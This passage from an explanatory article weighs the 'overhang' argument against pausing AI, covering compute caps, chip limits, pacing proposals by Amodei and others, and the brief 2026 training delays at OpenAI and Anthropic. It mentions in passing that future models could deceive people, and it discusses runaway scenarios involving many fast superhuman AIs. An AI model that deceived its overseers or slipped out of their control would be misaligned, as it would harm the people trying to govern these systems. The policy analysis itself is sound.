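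Companies that limit themselves can also suddenly change their minds. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) also questions whether the industry should be left to police itself.

Governments can prevent a jump by gradually lifting a limit on the size of training runs. AI Impacts recommends raising the limit over time, or requiring safety checks on each large run, rather than letting the limit expire. Suppose a pause has left the largest permitted run at one-sixteenth of the size it would otherwise have reached, and the largest run would double in size every six months without a limit. If regulators raise the limit fourfold every six months, the gap halves each time and closes after two years. Progress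 would be faster than usual during those two years, but no single training run would close the whole gap.

### Does racing avoid a jump?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that fast progress is safer. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a world that has raced ahead, where the smartest AI needs a large share of all existing computing power. That AI might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. Once training ended, the chips used for it would also be free to run copies of the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence probably has thresholds, so change might not be gradual even if all the hardware were always in use.

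A defender of steady progress can accept that there is a threshold and still want to reach it while there are fewer chips, for the reason Shulman and Sandberg gave. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and racing brings the threshold forward from year 4 to year 2. The stock is then 4 times today's when AI reaches the threshold, instead of 16 times. But this works only if racing doesn't speed up chip production. If the race makes the stock grow 4-fold a year, it is already 16 times today's in year 2, so the jump is just as big and comes two years sooner.

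This is the main weakness in OpenAI's version of the argument. Altman later sought money for chip manufacturing, and *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that this contradicts his stated worry about overhangs. The post's author has since added that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument an excuse. Altman's motives don't affect whether the argument is correct, but a company that wanted to avoid an overhang would have good reason not to help increase the stock of chips.

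Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that racing would give safety researchers what they need. They think making AI safe takes a long sequence of discoveries, and that building dangerous systems earlier can't speed it up.

### What each kind of pause leaves running

Most proposals for a pause would stop only the largest training runs. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thinks such a limit would leave 90% of the overhang problem, because chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as they do now. If governments froze the size of training runs for two years while algorithms improved at their usual rate of 3-fold a year, the permitted runs could become 9 times as effective. If the computing power available for bigger runs also kept growing at its usual 4-fold a year, lifting the limit could then allow runs 16 times as large.

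Laboratories might even improve algorithms faster, because they couldn't compete by training bigger models. AI Impacts was sceptical in 2023. It doubted that people who specialise in scaling could easily switch to inventing algorithms, and asked why laboratories weren't already making as much algorithmic progress as they could. Some methods also become useful only at large scale. The staffing objection is weaker now that AI systems do part of the research, because a laboratory that can't use its chips for a big training run can use them to run more of these systems.

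A pause of this kind could therefore leave a bigger algorithmic overhang if researchers found a new type of learner that needed little compute, and it would not stop them from running that learner within the limit. One commenter suggests setting a limit at least 100 times lower for systems that learn very differently from today's models. But regulators would have to recognise such a system, and small runs are much harder to detect than large ones.

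Another commenter worries that a pause on language models would push researchers towards a less controllable type of AI. The commenter adds that a pause might also help, by leading laboratories to put more effort into building useful agents out of existing models, which do much of their reasoning in readable text.

Governments could instead limit chips. AI Impacts says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive, since less hardware would then sit unused. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a version of this, which two of them described to Nautilus. For about ten years, manufacturers would replace chips that can train leading models with chips that can only run existing ones. People could keep using AI, and factories could stay busy, without adding to the hardware available for training. This would remove much of the pause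 overhang but not the algorithmic one, because researchers could still look for methods that needed only the chips already made.

A limit on research compute would slow algorithmic progress too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips, and cap the share that goes to making models more capable. Experiments on algorithms would count towards the cap. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The remaining chips would serve customers or support safety research, so a company could quickly move them back to capabilities research if the cap ended. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the limit. Returning from 15% to 64% would immediately give its researchers more than four times as much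 compute, even if it had bought no chips in the meantime.

Stopping all AI research would avoid a backlog of new methods, but inspectors would have to look for ideas and small experiments as well as data centres.

### From pausing to pacing

By 2026 many people who wanted to slow AI down had switched from talking about a pause to talking about "pacing", a word used in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check, not halting training or technical progress.

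Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their safety would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes today's models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His reasoning resembles OpenAI's 2023 argument. If time is most valuable when powerful models exist, it makes sense to wait until then to slow down, and OpenAI said that year that laboratories would probably need to slow down at critical moments. But a late slowdown would begin with far more chips in data centres and with AI systems already helping to improve algorithms, so any backlog would build up faster than in 2023.

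Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because governments could adjust the speed as their confidence in their ability to cope changed. A moderate limit that stays in place avoids the sudden restart that the overhang argument depends on. It can still create a backlog if chips accumulate faster than developers are allowed to use them.

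In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Among other measures, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. This would interrupt the loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, even if the company kept all its chips busy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a much longer slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China.

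### The short pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back large training runs in 2026. In August OpenAI paused its biggest run for a few weeks to improve security and do more testing, after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. It restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra a few days later. Astra's high scores aren't evidence of catch-up, because the model already existed when the pause began.

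The pause was also too short to show up in public measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was rising by about 16 points a year, so a complete three-week stop would hold it back by less than one point. Single releases have raised the record by much more, so nobody could tell from the index whether OpenAI made up the lost time.

Anthropic delayed longer, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said they would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

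In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, so the company recovers about 95% of the lost time. He thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Amodei may have been thinking of the next model's release date, which could slip by weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule.

Lifland's figure is a forecast that depends on research continuing during the delay. It estimates how little a company gives up by postponing one stage of training, and is little help in predicting what would happen if research stopped too. In early December, Anthropic hadn't yet begun the postponed run, so there was no catch-up to measure. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough in January.
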